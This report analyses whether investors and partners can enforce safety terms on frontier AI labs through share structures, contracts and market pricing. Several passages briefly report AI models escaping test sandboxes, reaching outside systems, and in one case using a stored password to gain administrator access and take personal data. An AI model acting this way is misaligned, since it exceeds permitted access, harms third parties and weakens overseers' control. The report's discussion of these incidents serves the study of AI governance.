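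## Whether investors and partners have the power to enforce safety terms

An investor who wants a lab to accept safety-linked pricing, or to pay its risk evaluators in cash, has to persuade or outvote the people who run it. No outside investor can outvote them at Anthropic or OpenAI. Partners that supply money, computing and customers have more influence in practice, but their known conditions concern growth, corporate structure and payment, not safety.

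### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate owning the company from controlling it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains what each class can do.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
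| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The co-founders hold the single Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which include shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. Founder LLC votes as most of its members wish, so any four founders can decide the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the 50.1%, and the founders also own Class A shares.

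Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both stakes are entirely Class N stock, so the two largest corporate backers cannot take part in general votes. Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

Public shareholders have few votes. Amazon's 14.7% stake in the company makes up 33.9% of Class N, so Class N must be about 43% of all shares and Class A about 57%, or roughly 7.5 billion shares. The 980 million shares in the public offering are about 13% of Class A. An investor who bought all of them, for $81.3 billion, would have had between 6% and 7% of the votes on general matters.

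Public shareholders can't easily gain control of Anthropic by buying more shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its voting structure could hinder an unwanted merger, an attempt to remove directors, or a tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders). Investors can still sell their shares, so their views on safety can affect Anthropic's share price even though they can't enforce safety terms by voting.

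The founders' control could last a long time. A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause leaves Founder LLC, but the Class F share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, so shareholders will be able to vote on only about a third of the board each year.

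### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust elects four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but it can choose directors who would. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money from a month's delay that cost shareholders $550 million. That makes the Trust the most natural ally for an investor who wants a safety term that Anthropic's managers oppose.

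Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not have much expertise in AI safety. In a forum comment some months before the company's listing, business ethics professor Ewan Kingston listed three trustees: the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. He thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but concerns about losing control of AI less well. After reading the prospectus, thezvi similarly concluded that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, though, and a director doesn't need to understand how a model works to insist on an outside audit.

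Until the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* calls this power a "kill switch" (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Amending the company's founding document to alter the Trust was harder because it also required the consent of at least 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

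The founders and employees now appear to have the power to overrule the Trust if they act together, according to thezvi. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes are those who have pledged the most stock. That may make them less eager for a quick release than the average shareholder, but they also work for the founders they would be voting with.

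### What OpenAI's investors can do

OpenAI's investors have even less formal power over the board. Fried and Reiter explain that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests.

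Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, according to the two companies' announcement, and SoftBank reported a stake of about 11% that December. Neither stake came with the power to elect a director. Private agreements may give the two investors other rights, such as vetoes over terms that would make their shares less valuable, but rights of that kind protect their money and wouldn't let them order another month of testing.

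The Foundation's own powers would be enough to enforce a safety metric. Its committee could announce that it will block any release that fails an outside audit, and no shareholder could overrule it. But it is unclear whether the Foundation would act, because all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board and would mostly be checking their own decisions. In an interview with Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, Fried said that Sam Altman had selected the current board and that it would probably do nothing drastic in the near term.

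### Shareholder proposals at Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to listed companies whose shareholders can put proposals to a vote every year, but the founders have enough votes to defeat them. Google and Facebook went public with share structures that concentrated votes in their founders' hands, and those structures remain. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half at Google's parent, Alphabet.

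Founder control makes the results of shareholder votes easy to misread. A proposal that Zuckerberg opposes at Meta can get at most 39% of the votes, because he controls the rest. If it gets 30%, then about 77% of the votes he doesn't control were in favour. Most shareholder proposals at American companies are also advisory, so the board could ignore one that passed.

Big investors have begun to take positions on AI. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) reviewed 65 large investment managers and found that 26 had published explicit expectations for how companies should govern AI. Another 15 described raising the subject with companies. No shareholder proposal on AI had succeeded, but these proposals received nearly twice as much support as comparable ESG proposals.

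These managers ask for directors who understand AI, a board-endorsed policy, and annual reports that explain how AI affects the company's strategy and risks. None of these is a safety metric, and a lab could meet all these expectations and still release a model that had failed its tests. The expectations also apply to every listed company that uses AI, from banks to supermarkets, and few of those train frontier models.

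Meta's record on children's safety suggests how much a determined founder can resist shareholder pressure. Activist shareholders raised the issue at annual meetings for years, and Meta pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. The activists had identified a real financial risk but could not make Meta act on it before then. This fits the view that companies act on investors' warnings only once the law makes them pay.

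Investors also find it harder to influence a lab through the share price when it belongs to a large group. Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion in mid-November 2026, mostly because of businesses such as search advertising and cloud computing. An investor who thought Google DeepMind was reckless would have to sell Alphabet shares, giving up a stake in those businesses too.

### Why insulation weakens both sides

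A pension fund that wanted Anthropic to publish an outside audit before each release would lose the vote if the founders opposed it, and so would a hedge fund that wanted shorter tests. Control by founders or trustees removes both kinds of pressure and leaves these decisions to the judgment of a few people.

Anthropic's founders have used that freedom to turn down some revenue. They restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and decided not to build image or video generators so that they could use the computing power for research and safety. They describe these choices in a document meant to sell shares, but a shareholder focused on the next quarter might well have objected to both. The document also contains plans that a cautious shareholder would oppose. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself because the company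 expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Insulation from shareholder votes probably hurts cautious investors less than those who want faster growth, at least for now. Cautious investors would have lost most votes even under ordinary rules, given that BlackRock supported only about 4% of environmental and social proposals in 2024 and no AI proposal has passed anywhere. Investors who want faster growth outnumber them, so they have more to gain from votes that count.

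Fried and Reiter argue that insulation may also lead people like Anthropic's trustees to do too much, because nobody can replace them and they gain nothing personally from achieving the mission. They could then harm investors and defeat their own purpose. This risk is separate from the usual criticism, which is that such trustees will give in to investors and do too little.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and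 Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever went against the board's decision and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

The boycott explains only part of the fall in Unilever's shares, because the company also warned about rising costs that week and made an unpopular takeover bid the following January. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The larger limitation is that Fried and Reiter find only three companies that have ever had such a sharp conflict between investors and guardians built into them (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

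Their argument still matters for safety-linked pricing. Investors who fear that a board will sacrifice their money without warning may charge more for capital, whether or not the lab is careful. A published metric could reassure them. If investors know that a failed audit delays a release by one month and that a pass allows it, they can estimate the expense in advance. They can't do that if the expense depends on what a few trustees think is right.

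### What partners' contracts depend on

A partner can enforce terms without votes if it controls something the lab needs. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion tranches, NDTV Profit reports. Amazon releases each tranche when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity.

OpenAI's partners have used conditions too. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it said it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December. This is the best evidence that conditional funding can accompany a major change at a frontier lab. But OpenAI wanted to restructure anyway because that would make it easier to raise money, so the condition may have affected only the timing.

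The most unusual condition is in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, where some terms depend on when OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models themselves would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

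| Money or right | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Amazon's $15 billion for Anthropic | Computing capacity |
| Interest rate on Broadcom's notes from Anthropic | Revenue |
| Half of SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI | Restructuring by a set date |
| $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon pledged to OpenAI in 2026 | Reportedly a stock market listing or AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft (2025 terms) | Ends when experts verify AGI |
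| Nvidia's payments under its Ohio guarantee | A building ready for service, then missed rent |

None of these conditions depends on a safety metric. The phrase about guardrails comes closest, but the announcement did not define the guardrails or attach a price to them. Several conditions reward the lab for moving faster. Anthropic gets its next $5 billion sooner if it adds computing capacity sooner, and under the 2025 terms OpenAI would have kept more of its revenue once it reached AGI. A safety metric added to these contracts would have to compete with these incentives.

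The AGI clause does show that companies will let outsiders settle a vague technical question with billions of dollars at stake. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have a panel decide whether a system counts as AGI, which is at least as debatable as whether a lab has adequate controls. A lender and a lab could therefore agree on a panel to judge the lab's controls.

Withholding a tranche would put little pressure on Anthropic today. Suppose Amazon held back $5 billion for a month until an audit was complete. Anthropic could borrow that amount at around 8.5%, at a cost of about $35 million, or use its own cash, since $5 billion is less than 4% of the cash it had in September. By comparison, a month's delay cost the lab in the earlier example $550 million. The threat would be far more serious for a lab with little cash and no other lender.

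Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more power as distributors. Their cloud services accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In the earlier example, a new model earned the lab $500 million a month in extra profit. If the three companies refused to sell it until it passed an audit, the lab could lose up to $240 million a month, over 13 times what it would save in a year from a five-basis-point loan discount. The loss would be smaller if customers bought directly from the lab instead. The cloud companies would also have to act together, because a customer refused by one could go to another. But an agreement among competitors not to sell a product could break competition law.

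Amazon and Google have little financial reason to try to enforce safety terms. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake and $1.8 billion to Google's. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. Amazon therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder, a supplier and a distributor.

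Long contracts also reduce a supplier's bargaining power. Before signing, a supplier can refuse to provide chips without a safety term, but afterwards it must deliver unless the contract lets it suspend service over safety. Anthropic has already signed for about $900 billion of purchases and leases with several competing suppliers, so each supplier's main chance to add a safety term is when Anthropic wants more capacity or needs another backstop.

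### Bargaining when investors compete

Investors can demand fewer rights when others are waiting to take their place. *When Everyone Wants In*, the law firm Goodwin's May 2026 review of terms in the most competitive AI financings, describes founders who obtain control of the board, ten votes per share, and vetoes over mergers, later funding rounds and executive hiring. Founders are asking for more of these terms at once, and in earlier rounds, than they used to.

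Founders also limit investors' vetoes. For example, an investor might be able to block a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of its investment. Goodwin's list of terms does not include safety. Investors who accept limits on their veto over a sale are unlikely to get a veto over model releases.

One reason for this weakness is the amount of money available to invest. In mid-2025, private funds had a record $4.63 trillion left to invest, and many had limited time to do so. A fund that insisted on an audit would make its offer less attractive than a rival's.

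Goodwin stresses that these terms are confined to a small part of the market and that ordinary start-ups still give investors the usual protections. But frontier labs are in that small part. The terms also tend to last, so if enthusiasm for AI fades and labs have to compete for money again, investors may regain influence over price long before they regain any votes.

Founders could use their bargaining power to improve safety. A founder whom every investor wants to back could write a safety condition into the deal, and investors would probably accept it in order to invest. The condition would still bind the company later, when money was tighter and the temptation to cut tests was stronger.

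### Power without rights

Investors may have more power than their votes and contracts give them. A lab that will need more money next year has a reason to please those who might provide it, even if they have no right to give it orders. Fried and Reiter cite work by Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capital funds can use the prospect of the next instalment of funding to press a start-up to give safety a lower priority. Large technology partners can do the same. Fried and Reiter also cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission.

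The clearest example of a partner's influence is from November 2023, when Microsoft, which had no vote on OpenAI's board, helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. In 2024, TIME asked whether Anthropic could withstand similar pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised over the previous year.

Anthropic could probably do without any one backer for now, because its cash and short-term investments in September were almost twice the computing bills due over the following year. But its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than those bills alone, and much larger payments are due later. If growth stopped, Anthropic would need investors again, and they would have influence beyond what its share classes give them.

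Informal power is also easier to use for speed than for caution. An investor can offer a lab more money to grow faster, which benefits the lab, but to get more testing it has to threaten to leave, which works only if nobody else will step in. Weiss and the *Harvard Law Review* note both predict that investor pressure will favour profit. A cautious investor would need to be very large, or act with others, for its departure to matter.

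OpenAI is more exposed because it is still private and depends on a few large investors. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general of Delaware and California to modify the agreement that protects the Foundation's powers. If they agreed, investors would have weakened a safety control just by offering less for the shares. But the attorneys general could refuse, and they don't need OpenAI's shares to sell well.

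## How investors and partners have responded to labs' safety decisions

No frontier lab is known to have changed a safety decision because its capital became cheaper or more expensive. Backers forced OpenAI to reverse a decision in 2023, but they did so by threatening to take its staff, not by raising the price of its capital, and the dispute was only partly about safety. When several labs slowed their work in 2026, share prices moved in both directions. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell sharply in September after OpenAI's chief executive backed a slower pace. Anthropic's shares jumped in November after it delayed a model. Other news on both days makes it hard to tell what investors thought of the caution itself.

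### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had almost no warning. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% that day, cutting its market value by about $47 billion.

OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but one of them, Microsoft, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

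The threat to OpenAI was that it would lose nearly all its employees. This is closer to a refusal to invest than to a price, since nobody had offered the company capital on worse terms.

It is also unclear whether the board was making a safety decision. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal in 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. But Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal as a director, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The episode is good evidence that backers can undo a board's decision within days, but weaker evidence that they would do so if a board blocked a model that had failed safety tests.

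### SoftBank's fall on 14 September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on labs to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, and Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing safety concerns.

When trading resumed in Tokyo on Monday, SoftBank fell by as much as 13.2%. NDTV Profit reported these falls later in the session:

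| Company | Connection to AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | Nearly 12% |
| Kioxia | Makes memory chips | More than 6% |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | About 5.4% |
| Samsung Electronics | Makes memory chips and electronics | About 4% |
| Tokyo Electron | Makes chipmaking equipment | 0.4% |

Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) likewise linked that day's falls in technology shares to the calls for a slowdown. This is weaker evidence that investors punish caution than it looks, because SoftBank's shareholders had received two pieces of bad news at once. A slower pace could reduce what OpenAI earns, and a cancelled listing would make SoftBank wait longer to sell its OpenAI shares, which lenders had already been reluctant to accept as security for a loan.

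The chip companies' shares help separate the effect of the slowdown from that of the delay to OpenAI's listing. A slowdown could hurt these companies because labs might buy fewer chips, but they had much less to lose from the delay. Shares in the four companies fell by about 4% on average. If SoftBank's shares normally moved by the same percentage as theirs, the slowdown would explain about 4 points of SoftBank's fall and the delay the other 8. But SoftBank's shares may usually move more, because it has a large stake in one AI company and borrows heavily.

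| SoftBank's usual move when the chip companies move 1% | Fall explained by the slowdown | Fall left for the listing and other news |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8 points |
| 2% | 8% | 4 points |
| 3% | 12% | None |

The listing could therefore account for most of SoftBank's fall or for none of it. The chip companies' falls are better evidence that investors disliked the prospect of a slower pace, although those falls may also have had other causes.

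SoftBank's shares had fallen almost as far in April without any safety news, dropping by as much as 11% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed targets for sales and new users (NDTV Profit, 2026). The cloud companies CoreWeave and Oracle and the chipmaker AMD fell by about 3% in early American trading. Investors use all these companies as substitutes for OpenAI's shares, which they cannot buy on a stock exchange. An analyst said at the time that investors would react badly to "any hint of slowing spend". A 12% fall is therefore about what SoftBank's shareholders can expect when investors think OpenAI will earn less, whatever the reason.

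### What an event study could establish

An event study would start by estimating how SoftBank's shares would have moved on an ordinary day with the same market conditions. The difference between that estimate and the actual move is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (a + b × market's return)

Researchers use earlier trading, usually over several months, to estimate *a*, the share's average drift, and *b*, how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose *a* is zero, *b* is 1.5 and the Tokyo market fell 2% on 14 September. SoftBank should then have fallen 3%, so a 12% fall would be an abnormal return of −9%. If its abnormal returns were typically around 3% in either direction, one of −9% would be very unlikely to be chance.

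That would show that something unusual had happened to SoftBank, but not which announcement caused it, because investors learned of both before the Tokyo market opened. Comparing SoftBank with other AI companies instead of the whole market wouldn't solve the problem. Those companies also responded to the slowdown, so the comparison would remove the effect that a study of safety news is meant to measure.

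An event study also cannot show why investors sold. They may have expected lower sales, or they may have inferred that AI was more dangerous than they had realised because the people building it wanted to slow down. Some may have expected governments to step in. Selling is a penalty for caution only if investors were reacting to lower expected sales. If they sold because they thought AI was more dangerous, they were penalising danger, which is what supporters of safety-linked pricing want.

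The fall also cost SoftBank's shareholders money, but not OpenAI. It could affect OpenAI indirectly if SoftBank had less money to invest, but Altman did not withdraw his support for a slower pace, and two weeks later OpenAI became even more cautious.

### OpenAI's pauses and its fundraising

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. Heath (2026) reported the decision on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about safety, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

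That same month, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, 64% above its valuation early in the year. The August pause evidently did not lead it to ask for a lower valuation. By the start of December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026).

Investors who held back from OpenAI disliked how fast it was spending money and how little it revealed about its accounts, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. In September, OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's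 was $567 million, according to Realtid's *OpenAI stöter på motstånd* (2026). Investors had also turned against AI companies in general, partly because they feared tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

The shelved model could still have played a part. The Paypers (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that it forecasts revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. An investor who thought that shelving the next model made that growth less likely would offer a lower price, and might describe the problem as one of revenue rather than safety.

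Even if the shelved model explained the whole reduction in OpenAI's valuation, the direct cost would be modest. Raising $20 billion on top of a $1.25 trillion valuation gives the new investors 1.57% of the company, compared with 1.41% at $1.4 trillion. The difference is worth about $2.1 billion to the existing owners, or roughly what four of the one-month delays in the earlier example would cost. The $10 billion that OpenAI no longer expects to raise may matter more, because it would cover about ten weeks of operating losses at the latest rate. (Part of those losses is share-based pay, which uses no cash.)

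OpenAI's cancelled 2026 listing is the only financial decision that a lab has publicly attributed to safety. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, although TechCentral.ie presents the postponement as a result of Anthropic's listing. OpenAI's finances were also a good reason to wait, since a listing would have required it to publish them. It might have preferred to talk about safety instead, so Altman's explanation alone doesn't show that OpenAI gave up cheaper capital to be careful.

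### What moved Anthropic's valuation before it listed

Anthropic's October prospectus for investors included 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to KSAT. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a serious accident at any lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation.

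According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the prospectus also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had reached outside computer systems during tests. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access, changed system settings and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

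Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value did fall before the listing, but The Paypers links the reductions to financial news:

| When | Estimated or actual valuation | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | |
| Later in October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | Anthropic briefed investors on its finances |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some at $1.1 trillion | The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% in a day |
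| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | Anthropic set the price of its shares |

The financial briefing and the prospectus came out in the same month, so the first reduction may include some response to the warnings. The November market fall came two days after the midterm elections. Landymore suggests that fear of regulation contributed to the wider downturn. If it also contributed to the November fall, expected safety laws may have lowered Anthropic's value more than its own safety record did. That would fit the view that investors respond to danger mainly when the law makes companies pay for it.

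Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, on the same day that a group of scientists published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The shares opened 34% higher the next day, a bigger rise than early informal trading had suggested (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, three of the technology companies that know the labs best, bought shares privately at the same price, with no discount for the risks.

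The high price doesn't prove that investors ignored safety. Anthropic had warned about these dangers for years, so investors may already have allowed for them in their $2 trillion estimate. They may also have dismissed the risk factors as a legal precaution. A clearer test would require Anthropic to surprise investors with a safety decision after its shares began trading.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

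That happened 11 days after the listing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out proposals for AI laws and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

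Anthropic's six-week training delay is substantial for a frontier lab. Amodei said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher at $106.45.

The timing suggests that much of this rise had causes other than the announcement. If the announcement had caused all of it, the gain would be hundreds of times the cost of the one-month delay in the earlier example.

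| Time in New York | Anthropic's shares, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|
| Friday 27 November, close | Up 11.0% |
| Monday 30 November, 8:53 a.m. | Up more than 3% |
| 9:30 a.m., market opens | Up about 7% |
| 12:50 p.m. | Up 10.5% |
| 4 p.m., close | Up 15.9% |

Anthropic's shares had dropped below $83 in a broad sell-off of AI companies. They began to rebound on Friday, their best day since the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). On Monday they were already rising before the market opened, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Axios prepared its report on the training delay, Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), at 9:07 a.m., though Amodei may have published the essay somewhat earlier. The shares gained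 roughly another four points by the opening, and this part of the rise best fits the news.

Most of the remaining gain came later in the day. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to the recovery in AI shares and did not mention the delay. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reported gains at Broadcom, CoreWeave and Nvidia as well.

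Alphabet's shares rose by more than 7%, according to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026). Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, but the $14.57 rise in Anthropic's share price added only about $26 billion to the value of that stake. A 7% rise in Alphabet's shares was worth roughly $245 billion, so about nine-tenths of it must have come from something else, which may have lifted Anthropic's shares too.

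Index funds also had to buy Anthropic's shares that day, regardless of the delay, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Those funds tend to buy near the end of the day, when Anthropic's shares made some of their largest gains.

An event study could not show whether the delay caused Monday's rise in Anthropic's shares, because only five daily price changes came before the announcement, far too few to estimate how the shares normally respond to the market. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on Monday, so if the shares normally moved in line with it, their abnormal return was about 14%. But on Friday they had risen nearly five times as much as the index. If that were normal, Monday's abnormal return would be only about 9%. Even a large abnormal return might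 have had nothing to do with the delay, since the shares had beaten the index by almost nine points on Friday without a safety announcement.

The announcement could have lowered the share price by 1%, costing shareholders about $13 billion, and no one could have detected the effect within a 16% rise.

Investors may also have known about the delay already. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic had disclosed the same postponement in its October prospectus as a risk to investors, and later presented it as an act of leadership. If so, only the details were new, and they should not have moved the shares much.

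Investors who did welcome the news may have had reasons other than safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours, but investors could still have taken a delay as a sign that Anthropic's models were very powerful. Amodei also proposed that the law make every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. Shareholders might like a rule that slowed Anthropic's rivals as much as it slowed Anthropic.

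The delay also had little effect on the products Anthropic was already selling. The company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check when Anthropic originally planned to start training. If investors reward announcements like this one, a lab could gain by announcing delays that barely affect its business.

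Anthropic went ahead with the postponement even though its shares had been below their offer price only days before. But it had probably decided on the postponement before it listed, so this is a poor test of how it responds to shareholder pressure. A better test will come in January, when it must decide whether to extend the delay. Even then, other events could obscure investors' response. For example, holders of up to 303 million restricted Anthropic securities may be able to start selling them on 15 December.

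Google and Meta have much longer share price histories, but their size makes the effect of safety news on their share prices hard to detect. On 18 September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. If investors thought this would cost Google $10 billion, Alphabet's shares should have fallen by about 0.3%, which is less than they move on many ordinary days.

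### Lenders, guarantors and credit ratings

The summer's accidents did not stop lenders and suppliers from financing the labs. Nvidia agreed to its Ohio guarantee in August, the month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic obtained the $63 billion of equipment financing in October, after disclosing its own models' break-ins in July. Agreements this large take a long time to negotiate, so the partners may have made most of their decisions before the accidents. They could also have charged for the risk without saying so.

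Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, while OpenAI has no rating from the large agencies, which makes its borrowing more expensive. A rating measures how likely a company is to repay its debts, so an accident should affect it only if the agency expects lawsuits, lost customers or new laws to cost the company a lot of money. Investors cannot tell from the rating alone whether the agency considered those costs. Moody's warning, described earlier, was about how many guarantees Broadcom might take on, not the safety of the models that the equipment would run.

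Safety could still affect a lab's interest bill through its credit rating. If each notch changed the interest rate by 12.5 basis points, as on HP's credit line, a one-notch downgrade after an accident would cost a lab with $36 billion of debt $45 million a year. That is more than the usual sustainability-linked adjustment but less than a tenth of the cost of the one-month delay. The effect could be larger at the boundary of investment grade, because some funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated below it. An upgrade from BB+ to investment grade would therefore be particularly valuable to Anthropic, though steadier profits would probably do more to earn one than better test results.

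### When the US government penalised Anthropic

A customer can also punish a lab for being too careful. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which could also discourage military contractors from using Claude. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

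Anthropic sued the government over the label, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* notes. The $200 million contract was too small to put much pressure on the company, since it equals about a day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The threat to its sales to contractors was more serious.

Anthropic was still private, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted to the dispute. They had valued it at $380 billion that February, and the offering price in November valued it at about four times that, so the dispute evidently did not do lasting damage to its ability to raise money. But Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly in between that the dispute could have substantially lowered what investors were willing to pay without the effect being visible in the valuation.

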